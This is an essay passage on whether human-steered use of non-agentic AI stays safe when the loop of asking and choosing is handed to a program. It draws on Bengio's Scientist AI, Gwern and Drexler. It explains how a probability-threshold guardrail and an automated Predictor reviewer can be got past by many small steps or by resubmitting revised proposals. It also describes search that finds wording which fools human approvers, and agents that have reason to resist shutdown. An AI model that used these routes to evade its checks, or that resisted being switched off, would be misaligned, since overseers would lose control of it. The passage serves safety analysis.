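One reader agreed that the human does much of the steering but said the claim is false unless it is qualified. The model's text also changes the direction of the work, and the characters it imitates sometimes seem to pursue goals. A user could estimate the model's influence by repeating a session and choosing branches at random. If the text still drifts the same way, the user's choices did not cause the drift.

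K. Eric Drexler, who describes advanced AI as a collection of services, would have AI systems draft competing plans and let people choose among them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying he does not dismiss concerns about agents and takes their importance for granted. Competing plans can help a reviewer, because one plan may reveal what another leaves out. They help less if the systems give similar answers, as different language models often do, because all the plans could then share the same flaw.

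### What the Scientist AI would allow

Bengio and colleagues make a more formal case for an AI without goals of its own. Their Predictor only estimates how probable statements are, and it keeps no memory between questions. Identical questions should get identical estimates, so a user gains nothing by repeating one. The user has to change the question or supply their own plans to compare.

A loop can still turn the Predictor into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could do this, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answers. Adding the results to the next question gives the system an awareness of its situation that the Predictor alone lacks. Even asking for a plan brings back some risk, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed can resemble maximizing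 a reward.

The same paper proposes a human loop for science. The AI suggests theories and the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, people run the experiments, and the results improve the theories. This loop also feeds observations back, but it selects experiments for the information they provide, and people decide what to do in the world. The paper still calls for a guardrail to screen out dangerous experiments.

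In the 2026 version, the guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates. Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified. The guardrail withholds an answer if

logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where logit p is ln(p/(1−p)) and α is a fixed threshold. A long session could test this rule severely. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 80 answers raises the left side by 0.09. The guardrail releases them all, but if the increases add up, the probability of harm goes from one in a million to about one in 750.

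Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total risk of a deployment, and they let the guardrail consider earlier questions. They also require any code that chooses among the Predictor's outputs to use explicit criteria that people can audit. A person choosing by hand rarely writes down their criteria, and may not know them. The safety proof does not cover adversarial questions, such as requests that a user keeps rewording until one gets through.

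### A person compared with an internal search

Suppose a model could either search through plans internally or answer a person's questions one at a time. The most obvious difference is the number of options examined. Someone who reads one plan a minute examines 60 in an hour, which allows about 6 bits of selection. A program that scores a million plans a second examines 3.6 billion in an hour, which allows about 32 bits.

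When people only pick among the model's answers, this gap protects them from plans that the model almost never writes. It protects them much less when a new question makes such a plan likely, as in Veedrac's story, where the builder needed only two answers. A person also starts from better options, because training has already made most of the model's answers sensible, while a search program may spend much of its time on nonsense.

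The person also reads what they choose. An internal search can discard thousands of plans that nobody sees, whereas a shop owner who revises a plan by hand can notice when a reminder to leave a review turns into a payment for one. This check depends on the person's ability to judge the plan. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how human judgment lost its value in advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players won more games by choosing well among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

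A reviewer of plans could reach the same point, and Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a tool. One suggested remedy is to carry out only plans that people have verified, or to demand a mathematical proof that a plan won't kill everyone. Such checks are practical for a short program or a theorem, but nobody knows how to state such a proof for a plan to simulate a brain, let alone check it.

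A larger advantage of a non-searching oracle is that it doesn't search for plans its user will approve. If a plan works only when someone approves it, an internal search will tend to favor plans that win approval. With billions of options, it may find wording that makes a terrible plan look good. A person choosing among a non-searching oracle's answers also favors convincing plans, but the effect is much weaker. If one answer in 10,000 is a dangerous plan that would fool the user, picking the best of 20 raises the chance of choosing one to at most one in 500. Over many rounds of revision, the chance can rise above that limit. A model trained on users' approval may also have learned to sound convincing before the session starts.

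A search by hand is also easier to stop. A non-searching oracle does nothing between questions, so the user can end the search by closing the chat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent, by contrast, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal. But closing the chat doesn't undo a plan the user has already carried out or stop a competitor who has the same model.

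The human loop brings back part of the danger. A person can still find a harmful plan, fail to recognize that it is harmful, and carry it out, especially if the goal is beyond their understanding. But they are much less likely to face a system that has searched for a way to deceive them or keep them from stopping.

### Handing the loop to a program

Veedrac's script would have removed most of these protections. It asks the questions in place of a person, and a slightly longer script could also compare the results and start the next round from the best one. The model would still answer one question at a time without searching, but the script and the model together would fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because they would search possible plans for ones that score high on an objective.

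| | A person runs the loop | A program runs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Answers examined in an hour | About 60 | 36,000, at ten a second |
| Understanding | The person reads every answer | A person may read only the winner, or nothing |
| Pressure on the reviewer | The person favors plans that convince them | The program keeps whatever passes its test |
| Stopping | The loop ends unless the person continues | The loop continues until the program finishes or someone stops it |

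At ten answers a second, the program gets through 1,000 in less than two minutes and a million in 28 hours. If one in a million stain remover recipes gives off a lethal gas, the program has a 63% chance of finding one in those 28 hours. A person reading one recipe a minute would need almost two years to read a million.

People have strong reasons to let the AI run the loop without them. Gwern explains one with Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from speeding up the others. If a human accounts for half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. The incentive to remove the human grows as models get faster. Suppose a person takes one minute to read a plan. If the model takes ten minutes to write it, removing the person saves 9% of the time. If the model takes ten seconds, removing the person saves 86%.

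Keeping a person nominally in the loop may not help much. Gwern cites the US Air Force's difficulty in finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that this pressure was making their control a formality. Kees and janus see a similar temptation in their own project, because researchers could use records of how people steer a model to train a system that does the steering and saves everyone's time.

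AI companies are also selling more agentic models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they do so because customers want them and it makes business sense. One commentator recalls that in 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run on its own.

By 2026 the practice seems to have become common in some kinds of work. According to the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a typical Claude Code session that produces an article has one human prompt, while a typical chat has far more. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent compared several drafts, and most people who use Claude Code are software developers. But many leading models also reason at length before they answer, so a user may hand over part of the search without writing a script or even noticing.

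Some people keep the final choice for themselves. A program might score a million plans and show its owner the top five. Reviewing them takes the owner five minutes, but the program has already applied more than 17 bits of selection, and the top plans' scores are the most likely to be too high. The owner's review is also weaker than it looks if all five plans exploit the same flaw in the test.

Another option is to automate the review. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes installing a software patch and a Predictor, of the kind Bengio and colleagues want, that estimates the likely consequences. Both are subject to independent checks and operational controls. The Predictor can keep up with the agent, but the agent may revise a rejected proposal and submit it again. If the Predictor wrongly approves one dangerous proposal in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that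 submits 1,000 dangerous versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.
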